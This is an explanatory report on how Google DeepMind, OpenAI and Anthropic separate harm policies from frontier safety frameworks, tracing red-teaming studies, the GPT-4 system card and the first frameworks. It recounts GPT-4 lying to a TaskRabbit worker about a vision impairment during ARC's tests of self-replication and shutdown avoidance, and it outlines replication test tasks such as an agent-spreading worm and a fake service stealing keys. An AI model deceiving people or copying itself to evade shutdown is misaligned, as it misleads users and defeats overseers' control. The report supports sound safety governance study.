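# Harm policies and frontier safety frameworks inside AI companies

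## The two sets of rules and how they differ

Google DeepMind (the Google laboratory behind Gemini), OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude) each publish two sets of rules about the damage their AI models could do. The first set covers many harms, including harassment, fraud, discrimination, self-harm and child abuse. It governs what people may do with a model and what the model should decline to produce. These rules, together with the tests and enforcement based on them, are a company's harm policies. The second set covers a few abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. It describes how the company will look for those abilities and what it will do if it finds one. This kind of document is called a frontier framework, after the industry's term for the most capable models of the day.

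Both sets of rules cover biological weapons, but the main difference is that harm policies classify harms and uses, while frontier frameworks classify a model's abilities. A rule about uses can apply only once a person types a request. A model's abilities exist before anyone uses it, so the company can test for them in advance.

### Harm policies

A harm taxonomy is an ordered list of the kinds of damage an AI system can do to people or society. It forbids nothing by itself, but it helps a company decide what to write rules about and what to test. The list may be private. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, refers to the company's "internal risk taxonomies". Customers see the headings of a usage policy, which sets out what they may not do with the company's models.

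Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to its products, and begins with fifteen groups of prohibitions that hold for every user. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy*, which tracks changes to the policy, gives 12 November 2026 as the date the current version took effect. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, have five headings, and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has four. None of these lists sorts its entries by how bad the outcome could be. OpenAI, for example, bans defamation, real-money gambling and the development of weapons, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones, under one heading, "Protect people".

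The companies enforce their harm policies by acting against users' accounts. Anthropic may warn users, slow or limit their access, or suspend or terminate it. OpenAI says users who break its rules may lose access, and it lets them appeal. Google says on the support page for its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that it uses both automated systems and human review to detect misuse.

A usage policy is addressed to people, whereas a behaviour specification sets out how the model itself should act. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) consists mainly of direct instructions to the model, including a "chain of command" for reconciling instructions that conflict. It also contains some commitments by the company, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* points to one about how the company will use system messages (an operator's standing instructions to a model) in ChatGPT. Anthropic calls its equivalent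 a constitution. Google's nearest counterpart, *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app*, is much shorter. It names six kinds of output that Gemini should avoid, and Google writes in *Our approach* that it is training Gemini to follow these guidelines.

The usage policy and the behaviour specification can give different results in practice. A user who tricks a model into writing a phishing email has broken the usage policy even though the model complied. Conversely, Anthropic's products may block an answer in real time, but Anthropic notes that a block does not by itself mean the user has violated anything.

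### Frontier frameworks

A frontier framework is a company's voluntary policy for capabilities that could cause catastrophe. Google's is the *Frontier Safety Framework*, which reached version 3.1 in April 2026. OpenAI's is the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, and Anthropic's is the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. Laws have since added a third kind of document, the compliance framework, which OpenAI (2026) says applies relevant parts of its existing approach.

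Frontier safety frameworks cover only a few subjects. OpenAI tracks three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. Google has four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation (the misuse of a highly manipulative model in ways that cause large-scale harm); and a combined domain for automated machine-learning research and misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions). Anthropic's subjects include chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. The companies' severity thresholds also differ, from thousands of deaths or grave injuries at OpenAI to "existential threats" at Anthropic.

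Within each subject, the company writes one or more capability thresholds. A capability threshold describes a level of model ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. The description is usually a sentence or two, and the company then has to find tests that stand in for it. Google calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To set one, Google says, its staff identify the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then define the level as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to do so. They test for the level with "early warning evaluations" and set an alert threshold below it, so that they should be warned before a model reaches the level.

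OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. On 1 September 2026, the company announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level in any area. OpenAI says that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The finding did not depend on anyone misusing Astra, and it obliged OpenAI to build stronger safeguards. Two weeks earlier, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had reported that the company was rewriting the framework.

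Results of this kind reach the public mainly through system cards, the reports that companies publish with their models to describe tests and safeguards. Google calls them model cards, and according to Google DeepMind's *Our approach to safety*, they summarise results that separate safety reports give in full.

### The two schemes side by side

| | Harm policies | Frontier frameworks |
|---|---|---|
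| What the company classifies | A harm or a use, such as harassment or fraud | A capability, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon |
| Whom the rule binds | The user (a behaviour specification adds instructions for the model) | The company |
| What triggers it | A request, an output or a pattern of activity on an account | Evidence that a model has reached a threshold or is close to one |
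| When it applies | Whenever someone uses the model | Mainly before release, and again after a substantial change to the model; at the highest levels, during development |
| What follows | A refusal or a block; for the user, a warning, restrictions or a ban | Safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model before release; in some cases a halt to development |

The commitment in the last cell of the table is firmer at some companies than at others. OpenAI's wording is the strictest. It commits not to deploy a model that reaches a High threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, and for a Critical threshold it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. Google assesses whether its measures have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level, and it admits that this judgement will often be partly subjective.

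Anthropic no longer treats its thresholds as absolute conditions for release. For each threshold, its policy lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to the recommendations on its own. It argues that if one developer paused to build protections while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. Putting safeguards in place before release is therefore a plan at Anthropic and something closer to a rule at OpenAI.

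### Two requests

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a message that will frighten a former colleague into keeping quiet. All three usage policies explicitly forbid this. OpenAI prohibits threats, intimidation, harassment and defamation. Google prohibits content that facilitates bullying, intimidation or abuse, and Anthropic bars users from harassing an individual or coordinating others to do so. At least in Google's case, the instructions for the model also forbid it, since the Gemini guidelines exclude outputs that amount to bullying or threats. The model should therefore decline. If the user keeps trying, the company can restrict or close the account. If the model writes the message anyway, the safeguard has failed in that instance. Google concedes that this will sometimes happen because language models produce new and different responses each time.

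The frontier frameworks do not cover harassment. OpenAI's tracked areas do not include it, and a single threatening letter falls far below every company's severity threshold. Google's harmful manipulation domain concerns exceptional manipulative ability and large-scale harm, so a model could write very effective harassing letters without crossing any capability threshold. Any testing a company does for harassment happens outside its frontier framework.

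Now suppose the user asks for help in producing and spreading a dangerous pathogen. Under the harm policies, the model should again decline, and the user may lose access. Anthropic's ban is the most detailed. It covers designing, making and planning to deploy biological weapons, and separately covers altering an agent to make it more lethal, more transmissible or harder to treat. OpenAI's ban on weapons development includes biological weapons. Google's usage policy does not mention biological weapons, so the request would fall under its bans on facilitating terrorism and illegal activities, while the Gemini guidelines exclude "guides for building weapons".

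Under a frontier safety framework, the company's work starts long before a request arrives, and at OpenAI it starts with a measurement. A model reaches the High threshold if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. "Counterfactual" means that OpenAI compares the model's help with what the same person could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. If a model reaches this threshold, OpenAI must put safeguards against misuse in place before external release, along with security controls that meet its High standard. A model reaches the much higher Critical threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat without human intervention once it has the right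 equipment. OpenAI says it would then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

Google assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, and again for any later version whose new capabilities could undermine the original case for accepting the risk. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, version 3.1 of its framework added a lower tier, the Tracked Capability Level, to catch significant risks that appear before the critical level. When a model reaches the critical level, Google prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company may take into account what other public models can already do, reasoning that if they are similarly capable and have few protections, its own release probably adds little danger. Usage policies make no such allowance, so a user who harasses someone through Gemini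 breaks the rules even if another chatbot would have helped.

Anthropic's lower biological threshold resembles OpenAI's High threshold. It covers systems that can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and deploy weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing protections, which include classifiers (smaller programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones), payments to outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and security controls. Its recommendations for the industry at this threshold include quickly detecting usage policy violations, so on this point the frontier framework relies on the systems that enforce the harm policies.

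A refusal to write harassing letters and a refusal to help with a pathogen may look the same to a user, but a failure has different consequences for the company. If users can easily persuade a model to write the letters, the company has a defect to fix, but its frontier framework doesn't cover whether to launch the model. OpenAI's framework does prohibit deploying a model above its High threshold if users can easily persuade it to help with a pathogen.

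### How the companies describe the relation

Each company briefly addresses the division in its current framework. Google writes that its framework "complements" its wider responsibility and safety practices, which cover other risks as well as severe ones. It adds that the framework's measures can also be applied to models other than those that might pose a severe risk, and that other considerations may lead it to apply stricter measures than the framework specifies.

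Anthropic describes its policy on catastrophic risks as "only one part of our overall approach to safety". The company says it considers other risks important too, and that "our Usage Policy and societal impacts research address other concerns". It says it keeps the policy narrow to focus attention on the central measures against the catastrophic risks it prioritises most.

In a footnote to its definition of severe harm, OpenAI says its wider safety work covers a broad range of risks, including many below that threshold. It says the high bar exists so that the worst risks "receive attention commensurate with their magnitude".

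In these statements of scope, the companies say that lesser harms are covered elsewhere, and Anthropic says where, but they do not explain how they would handle a harm that began under one set of rules and grew into one covered by the other. Google comes closest. It draws on its internal taxonomies when it looks for severe risks, and it commits to keep assessing whether new domains belong in its framework. The usage policies contain less about how the two sets of rules connect. OpenAI calls its own "just one way" of setting expectations within a broader safety ecosystem, but neither OpenAI nor Google mentions its frontier framework by name in the rules it gives to users.

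## Up to March 2023: one list of harms

By March 2023, none of the three companies had published a frontier framework. OpenAI had rules for its customers, DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) had a taxonomy of harms, and Anthropic had published a large study of attacks on its models. The documents that covered weapons or cyberattacks listed them alongside subjects such as bias, fraud and offensive language.

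### OpenAI's rules for its customers

OpenAI's early rules were mostly about which applications developers could build on its models. The changelog on its usage policies page starts in February 2021, when OpenAI clarified that it did not permit generators of tweets or Instagram posts. It added detailed case-by-case requirements in March and information on code generation in August. In November 2021 it renamed the document from "Use case guidelines" to "Usage guidelines" and added a section of content guidelines, so the rules now covered what the models wrote as well as what developers built.

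During 2022 OpenAI gradually stopped requiring approval of applications in advance. In March it reorganised the rules around "App Review", and in June it sorted applications into categories with requirements for each. From 25 October, developers who had submitted an application no longer had to wait for approval, provided they complied with the policies. On 9 November OpenAI dropped the registration of applications and said it would look for violations with a mix of automated and manual methods. The approval requirement had been a kind of release condition, but it applied to customers' products rather than OpenAI's own models, and OpenAI had dropped it by the end of 2022.

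On 15 February 2023 OpenAI combined its use-case and content policies into a single set. A third-party copy of that version lists fourteen disallowed uses, ranging from child sexual abuse material, malware and fraud to dating apps, political campaigning and tailored financial advice not reviewed by a qualified person. One entry is "Activity that has high risk of physical harm", and the next is activity with a high risk of economic harm. The policy also required disclaimers on some products, such as consumer products in medicine, finance and law, and required chatbots to disclose that they were automated. OpenAI could ask a developer to change a product, and could suspend or close the developer's account after repeated or serious violations. The policy set no separate penalties for the most serious entries.

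### DeepMind's taxonomy

In December 2021, 23 researchers, most of them at DeepMind, published a much fuller list. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor et al., 2021) described 21 risks in six areas. The researchers wanted to help organisations make responsible decisions about language models, inform public debate, and guide research on reducing the harms. They illustrated most of the risks with an invented exchange between a user and a model. The last area has no such exchanges because its harms do not show up in a single answer.

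| Area | How the harm arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | The model reproduces unjust or offensive patterns in its training text | Asked what a family is, the model describes a man and a woman who marry and have children |
| Information hazards | The model reveals or infers true information that is private or dangerous | The model gives out a named person's home address |
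| Misinformation harms | The model gives false or poor information | A user describes symptoms of an aneurysm, and the model suggests a hangover |
| Malicious uses | A person deliberately uses the model to cause harm | A user asks for a virus to attack the Panama Canal's computer systems, and the model writes code that works or nearly works |
| Human-computer interaction harms | Users trust the model too much or treat it as human | An anxious user asks for therapy, and the model claims to be a qualified practitioner |
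| Automation, access and environmental harms | The costs and benefits of widely used applications fall unevenly | Customer-service workers end up monitoring a model's answers, with less autonomy and human contact |

Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022) described how they compiled the list in *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, a shorter revision for an academic conference. They first held workshops and discussions among DeepMind researchers to collect risks already seen and anticipate others. They then filled gaps by reviewing literature from computer science, philosophy, gender studies and political science, along with policy papers and news reports. The list therefore began with the views of people inside one company. The 2021 version acknowledged that responsible innovation also requires dialogue with affected communities and the wider public, and it expressed a hope to do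 more work with outside partners.

Both versions separate observed risks, for which evidence already existed, from anticipated ones. In 2021 the researchers classed all four malicious uses (disinformation, fraud, harmful code, and surveillance or censorship) as anticipated. By 2022 they had moved disinformation to the observed group and narrowed the entry on harmful code. The 2021 heading for that entry included weapons, meaning software for technologies such as autonomous weapon systems, while the 2022 heading mentions only cybersecurity threats. None of the 21 risk headings from 2021 refers to chemical or biological weapons, which all three companies' frontier frameworks now cover.

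In their 2021 taxonomy, Weidinger and colleagues deliberately excluded risks that they expected to depend on capabilities several years away, and risks that depend on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. For some of these they pointed readers to the literature on existential risk and AI safety. They loosened this boundary slightly in the 2022 version, saying that many of the risks they describe intersect with longer-term concerns, but they again referred readers elsewhere for a focused discussion. Both times they set some dangers aside because no current model could cause them, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic now keep their frontier frameworks narrow to focus on the worst outcomes.

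The 2021 paper also touches on when a company should hold a model back. It states that a model is not safe to deploy if developers have not sufficiently reduced the harmful language it produces. It also raises the question of what accuracy, if any, a model should reach on misinformation before a company can deploy it safely and ethically. The paper sets no threshold in either case. The closest it comes to a release condition concerns toxic and private content, which today falls mainly under harm policies.

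*Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) argued that harm taxonomies are invaluable for mapping possible damage but too broad for assessing a particular application. False statements, for example, may be a serious risk when a user asks about politics and a minor one when the user wants help with fiction. Companies that used a taxonomy therefore still had to design the tests themselves.

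### Anthropic's red-teaming study

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws. In 2022 Anthropic's Societal Impacts and Alignment research groups released a dataset of 38,961 such attacks on language models. To collect them, the researchers recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, nearly all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and asked them to make an AI assistant behave badly (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*).

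The workers attacked models of three sizes, with 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). At each size there were four versions:

- a plain language model with one sample conversation to turn it into a chatbot;
- a model with fourteen sample conversations in which the assistant was helpful, honest and harmless;
- a model using rejection sampling, which wrote sixteen answers and kept the two that a separate scoring model rated least harmful;
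- a model that Anthropic had trained to get high ratings from that scoring model, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Workers did not know which version was answering. After each turn they saw two possible replies and chose the more harmful one, and at the end they rated the success of the attack from 0 to 4. The researchers considered harm complex and subjective, so they did not define "harmful" and left the workers to decide. They then trained the scoring model on choices from attacks on the largest model given fourteen sample conversations, so the exercise supplied data for reducing harmful behaviour as well as measuring it.

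By the scoring model's measure, larger RLHF models were harder to attack, while the other versions showed no clear trend with size. That finding needs some caution because Anthropic had trained the RLHF models to do well on this measure, and the workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. Rejection sampling produced the most resistant models overall, though the researchers thought this was partly because those models gave evasive answers. Workers reported success in about 35% of attacks across all versions.

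To find out what kinds of harm the workers had sought, the researchers had reviewers label 1,000 attacks on two of the largest models with up to two of twenty tags each. They based the tags on published taxonomies, the technology industry's content moderation guidelines, and the hundred most harmful conversations in their own data. The five most common tags were discrimination and injustice; hate speech and offensive language; violence and incitement; non-violent unethical behaviour, such as lying and cheating; and bullying and harassment. Terrorism and organised crime, self-harm and child abuse were less common. Because reviewers also often used the tag "Other", the researchers thought a fixed list was unlikely to be complete.

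These counts describe what a particular group of people thought of trying. About 50 of the workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, and the instructions let everyone avoid upsetting subjects. Ganguli and colleagues saw no attacks that asked for malicious code, although the models had been trained partly on code. The counts are therefore poor evidence of which harms were most likely or most serious.

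Even for familiar harms, people disagreed about whether an attack had worked. Agreement among the original attacker and three reviewers was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. Researchers were still working on this problem in November 2026, when *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) cited the study.

The researchers were also unsure how to judge a model's instructions for building a bomb or making methamphetamine. Crowdworkers can recognise an insult, but the researchers did not know whether these workers understood weapons or chemistry. The amount of detail in an answer is not a reliable sign of how much it would help an attacker. They suggested asking outside organisations with the relevant expertise to do such tests. They did not tie any score to a decision about releasing a model.

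### The GPT-4 system card

OpenAI relied on experts of this kind to test GPT-4, its most capable model at the time, and published the results in March 2023 in a system card attached to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The card puts twelve risks in one list: hallucinations (false or nonsensical statements); harmful content; harms of representation, allocation and quality of service (OpenAI's term for several kinds of bias); disinformation; conventional and unconventional weapons; privacy; cybersecurity; "risky emergent behaviors"; interactions with other systems; economic impacts; acceleration (speeding up a race between AI developers); and overreliance. OpenAI noted that the categories overlapped and that it did not intend them as an ideal hierarchy. It chose the areas for expert testing partly from risks observed in earlier research, for which it cited DeepMind's 2021 taxonomy.

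From August 2022, OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts, in fields from fairness and healthcare to nuclear risks, to probe successive versions of GPT-4. It also built automatic tests that gave the model prompts designed to draw out content its policies prohibited, such as hate speech and advice on self-harm or illegal acts. Classifiers and human reviewers checked the answers. OpenAI compared an early version of the model, which had few safeguards, with the version it launched.

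For bias, the card mainly reports what testers noticed. Both versions continued to reinforce stereotypes, and some versions hedged when testers asked whether women should be allowed to vote. OpenAI focused its testing on how the model portrayed groups, and tested less for unfair decisions about opportunities or resources. The privacy evidence is also mostly examples. GPT-4 could connect a Rutgers University email address to a phone number with a New Jersey area code and explain its reasoning, and OpenAI concluded that people could try to identify individuals by combining the model with outside data. The company mentions automatic privacy tests among its safeguards but gives no scores.

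The weapons tests covered nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. Testers researched the same set of questions with GPT-4 and with ordinary search engines, and compared how long each took. Research with GPT-4 was faster, in some cases by several hours, and no less accurate. The testers thought the model would be most useful to people without formal scientific training. They also found many of its answers too vague or impractical to use, and could not get it to design new biochemical substances. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 was not enough to produce a weapon but could change what information was available to someone trying. The comparison with search engines is an early form of the "counterfactual" test in OpenAI's later framework.

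For cybersecurity, OpenAI contracted outside experts to try to find and exploit software flaws with GPT-4. The model could explain some flaws if the code was short enough to read at once, but was poor at building working attacks. It wrote realistic phishing messages when testers supplied background on the target. OpenAI considered it less effective than existing tools for complex work such as finding new vulnerabilities. That judgement no longer holds for OpenAI's models, now that Astra has met the Critical threshold.

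"Risky emergent behaviors" was the entry closest to the literature on catastrophic risk. OpenAI used the term for new abilities that might appear in more powerful models, especially the ability to carry out long-term plans and gain power and resources. OpenAI gave early access to GPT-4 to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason in steps and delegate tasks to copies of itself, then investigated whether the system could make money, copy itself to other servers and avoid being shut down. In one task, the model told a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for small jobs, that it had a vision impairment, and persuaded the worker to solve a test meant to keep out bots.

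ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating on their own. However, it could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task), and it did not have access to the version OpenAI released. That version could process more text at once and in some cases solved problems better. OpenAI acknowledged that ARC would need to test the final model and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge these abilities.

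The evidence for the other entries was just as varied. A tester gave GPT-4 tools for searching the chemical literature and placing orders, and it found purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug. OpenAI noted that someone could use the same method with dangerous compounds. For acceleration, the company asked forecasters how the launch might affect competition, and they predicted that delaying it another six months would reduce the risk. For economic impacts, it relied largely on existing research.

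### One set of safeguards, and no stated release condition

OpenAI applied much the same safeguards to harassment, illegal advice and dangerous chemistry. It trained GPT-4 to refuse such requests, partly by having another copy of the model grade its answers against written rules. The grader might classify an answer as a refusal in the right style, an evasive refusal, prohibited content or a safe reply, and the reward depended on the classification. OpenAI also rewarded GPT-4 for answering harmless requests, so that it would not refuse too often. Once the model was in use, automated systems and reviewers looked for violations of the usage policies, and the company could warn, suspend or ban users.

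OpenAI reported that these measures made GPT-4 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to respond to requests for disallowed content. On a standard set of prompts, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. The company also said that people could still get around the safeguards and that the model retained the underlying ability to produce harmful content.

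OpenAI did not present any of these results as a condition for release. The card does not specify a level of help with weapons that would have stopped the release, a maximum rate of toxic output or a required result from ARC, though OpenAI may have applied such limits internally. It described the launch as a balance between reducing risk, enabling useful applications and learning from deployment. ARC's findings could not have been a complete check on the product because ARC had not tested the final version.

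### Where researchers studied catastrophic risk

People at and around these companies were already working on catastrophic risk, mostly in research papers. DeepMind's 2021 taxonomy refers readers to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence, among other works, and to a 2021 paper whose lead author, Zac Kenton, also co-wrote the taxonomy. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), which appeared two months after the GPT-4 card, cites a 2016 paper on DeepMind's website about agents that people can safely interrupt, and a November 2022 report on lessons from the atomic bomb, written by Toby Ord for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The literature therefore separated catastrophic risk from other harms before company policy did, though some of the same people worked on both.

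OpenAI had one relevant commitment, in its Charter, a statement of the company's principles. It promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. The promise addressed the danger of a race, but it depended on another organisation's progress and left the details to case-by-case agreements.

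In the GPT-4 card, OpenAI also advised developers to test for dangerous abilities that might emerge in future models and to prepare for sudden jumps in what a model could do. It said developers should have assurance of sufficient safety above a "safety critical threshold", but did not say where that threshold lay or what would count as assurance. Companies began to set out answers in separate frameworks later in 2023.

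## May 2023 to May 2024: separate frameworks for catastrophic capabilities

In May 2023, the paper *Model evaluation for extreme risks* proposed separate tests for the most dangerous abilities of AI models, with decisions about training and release tied to the results. Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind was the lead author, and nine of his 20 co-authors also worked there. Two others worked at OpenAI and one at Anthropic. The rest came from universities and research organisations, including the Centre for the Governance of AI and ARC, the nonprofit that had tested GPT-4. Within a year, all three companies had published frameworks that take the same basic approach.

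### Why extreme risks got their own tests

Shevlane and colleagues called a risk "extreme" if the damage would be very large even relative to how widely people used the model. One measure was the scale of the impact, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic or environmental damage. The other was disruption to the social and political order, such as a war between states or a significant decline in the quality of public debate. The second measure is broad enough to include large disinformation campaigns, which DeepMind's 2021 taxonomy had listed among malicious uses.

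The researchers singled out these risks mainly because very few tests existed for harm on this scale, while developers could already measure gender and racial bias, truthfulness, toxicity and the copying of copyrighted text. They also cited a 2022 survey in which 36% of the AI researchers who responded thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They saw a weakness in rules based on how people use a model, such as the list of "high-risk" applications in the draft EU AI Act. Developers could not fully predict what a model would learn in training, and a model with dangerous enough abilities might pose a risk even in an apparently harmless product.

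The paper lists nine such abilities: cyberattack skills, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-term planning, AI development, situational awareness (for example, a model's ability to tell whether it is being tested) and self-proliferation (the ability to escape and run copies of itself). It proposes that developers test for these abilities and, separately, for a model's tendency to use them harmfully. Its rule of thumb is that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming someone misuses it or it acts against its developers' intentions.

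Shevlane and colleagues described this as an extension of existing testing. They left out two kinds of risk, though they considered both important. They excluded harm from models that do important tasks badly because existing tests of accuracy and reliability were already suited to it. They also excluded "structural" risks, which depend especially heavily on how AI interacts with social, political and economic forces, because testing a model reveals less about them.

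### From a catastrophe to a safeguard

The companies turned this proposal into a procedure. An appendix to version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes the first three steps for weapons and cyberattacks, and the rest of the policy covers the fourth.

1. **Choose a catastrophe.** Staff and outside experts describe who might attempt what kind of attack, with what methods and against what target. They estimate how likely and how damaging it would be, and how much a model would affect it.
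2. **Identify the capability it needs.** They work out what a model would have to add to existing resources, such as search engines and textbooks, to raise the risk past an unacceptable level.
3. **Test for that capability.** They look for measurable signs that a model has it or soon will.
4. **Tie safeguards to the result.** If the signs appear, the company must have particular protections in place before it trains the model further or releases it.

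These tests measure what a model could do without safeguards, while the tests behind harm policies measure how a product behaves. OpenAI, for example, checked whether GPT-4 would give advice on self-harm. Anthropic reasoned that capability tests should disregard safety training, because someone who stole a model could almost certainly remove it for less than 1% of the cost of training the model. A model could therefore refuse every dangerous request and still reach a threshold. Anthropic planned to test refusals and other protections later, before releasing a dangerous model.

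A model could cross a threshold between two rounds of tests, so Anthropic committed to testing after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that counts better methods as well as more computing power. It aimed to design the tests so that a model would fail them at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. A model that narrowly passed one round would have at most four times as much effective compute by the next, and so should still be below the danger level. This depends on Anthropic having estimated the margin correctly, which it acknowledged was difficult.

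### The first version of each framework

Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) on 17 May 2024.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | Misuse (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks); autonomy and replication | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; model autonomy | Autonomy; biosecurity; cybersecurity; machine-learning research |
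| Thresholds | AI Safety Levels, with the first three defined | Four grades in each category: Low, Medium, High and Critical | Seven Critical Capability Levels |
| When to test | Every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | As often as needed, including whenever effective compute more than doubles | Every sixfold increase in effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning (as an aim) |
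| Required response | Pause training or delay release until the next level's safeguards are ready | No release above Medium and no further development above High, counting the effect of safeguards | A response plan; if safeguards are not ready, a hold on release or development, or extra protocols |

Anthropic used the word "catastrophe" only for devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses, directly caused by a model, that would not otherwise have happened. Like Shevlane and colleagues, Anthropic left out broader social processes in which AI plays an indirect part. It credited the general design of its framework to Paul Christiano of ARC, one of Shevlane's co-authors, and to ARC's evaluations team.

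Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials, with stricter precautions at each step. Level 1 is for systems that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Level 2 is for models with early signs of dangerous abilities that are not yet reliable enough to be useful in practice. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at this level. A model reaches level 3 if it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or shows early signs of being able to replicate on its own. Anthropic did not yet define level 4, but promised to do so before training any level 3 model.

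The policy includes a detailed test for replication, with five sample tasks that would each take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. One task is to build a simple worm that spreads a copy of a language-model agent to poorly protected computers, and another is to set up a fake version of Anthropic's own service to steal customers' access keys. A model passes a task if it succeeds once in ten attempts, and it reaches the warning threshold if it passes at least half the tasks. Anthropic called the tasks placeholders and expected to change them. It had no comparable test to publish for biological weapons, and it acknowledged disagreement about which threats to worry about and what increase in risk would matter.

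If an alarm went off and the safeguards for the next level were not ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If the model had already reached the next level, the company would immediately restrict access to its weights (the numbers that make up the model), and executives would decide whether to delete them. Anthropic would release a level 3 model only if leading experts had tried and failed to get seriously useful help with a catastrophic attack from it. This was a firmer release condition than Anthropic sets today.

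Anthropic called the policy "complementary" to its work on misinformation, bias, toxicity and privacy, but the two were not completely separate. The level 2 safeguards include a usage policy, training the model to refuse harmful requests, a way for users to report dangerous outputs, and classifiers to detect harmful conversations. Anthropic explained that level 2 models still pose "a range of trust and safety, legal, and ethical risks". The first frontier framework therefore required Anthropic to have harm policies, although it did not specify how well they had to work.

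OpenAI graded every category on the same four-step scale, and it graded each model twice. The first score covered the model without safeguards, including versions OpenAI had trained for the misuse in question, and the second covered the model with safeguards. If the first score was High, OpenAI had to strengthen security against theft. The second score determined what OpenAI could do with the model, so it could release a dangerous model if the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI called its thresholds speculative and expected to refine them.

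The persuasion category, which OpenAI no longer tracks, shows how the scale worked at its lower end. A model scored Low if its writing was about as persuasive as a low-quality article, and Medium if it matched typical human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper. A High model would have the influence of a "country-wide change agent", and a Critical model could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI wrote that a Medium model would significantly help with typical scams, targeted phishing and biased journalism. The category covered both everyday fraud and threats to democracy, but only a High or Critical score could stop a release, so OpenAI's harm policies had to deal with the fraud.

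OpenAI said it used few categories because it wanted a minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably imagine, and wanted to "go deep" on each with specialist staff and tailored tests. It promised to keep searching for "unknown unknowns" that the list missed, partly by studying misuse it observed among real users. It described the framework as part of an approach to safety that also included reducing bias, hallucination and misuse. OpenAI's leadership would make decisions under the framework with advice from a new Safety Advisory Group, and the board could reverse them.

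Google DeepMind set separate thresholds for each danger instead of giving the whole model a level. A model reaches one of the two biological thresholds if it can significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat, and the other if it can help someone with at least a PhD develop a new one. It reaches the lower of the two thresholds for machine-learning research if it could, for example, triple the pace of algorithmic progress at a leading laboratory.

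This was the most tentative of the three documents. Google DeepMind called the framework exploratory and aimed to have it working by early 2025. It described five levels of security for model weights (0 to 4) and four levels of protection for released models (0 to 3), but did not yet specify which levels each threshold required. The lowest level of protection, labelled "status quo", consists of safety training and filters against general misuse, so the ordinary safeguards are again the base for the stricter ones. Google DeepMind wrote that the framework would complement its existing responsibility and safety practices, but did not name the harms those practices cover.

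Google DeepMind also tested for some dangers that its framework left out. It was already running tests for chemical, radiological and nuclear risks, which the framework listed only as candidates for future versions. The framework also omitted manipulation, although Shevlane and colleagues had reported a year earlier that Google DeepMind was developing tests for it. One was a game called "Make-me-say", in which a model has to get an unsuspecting person to say a chosen word.

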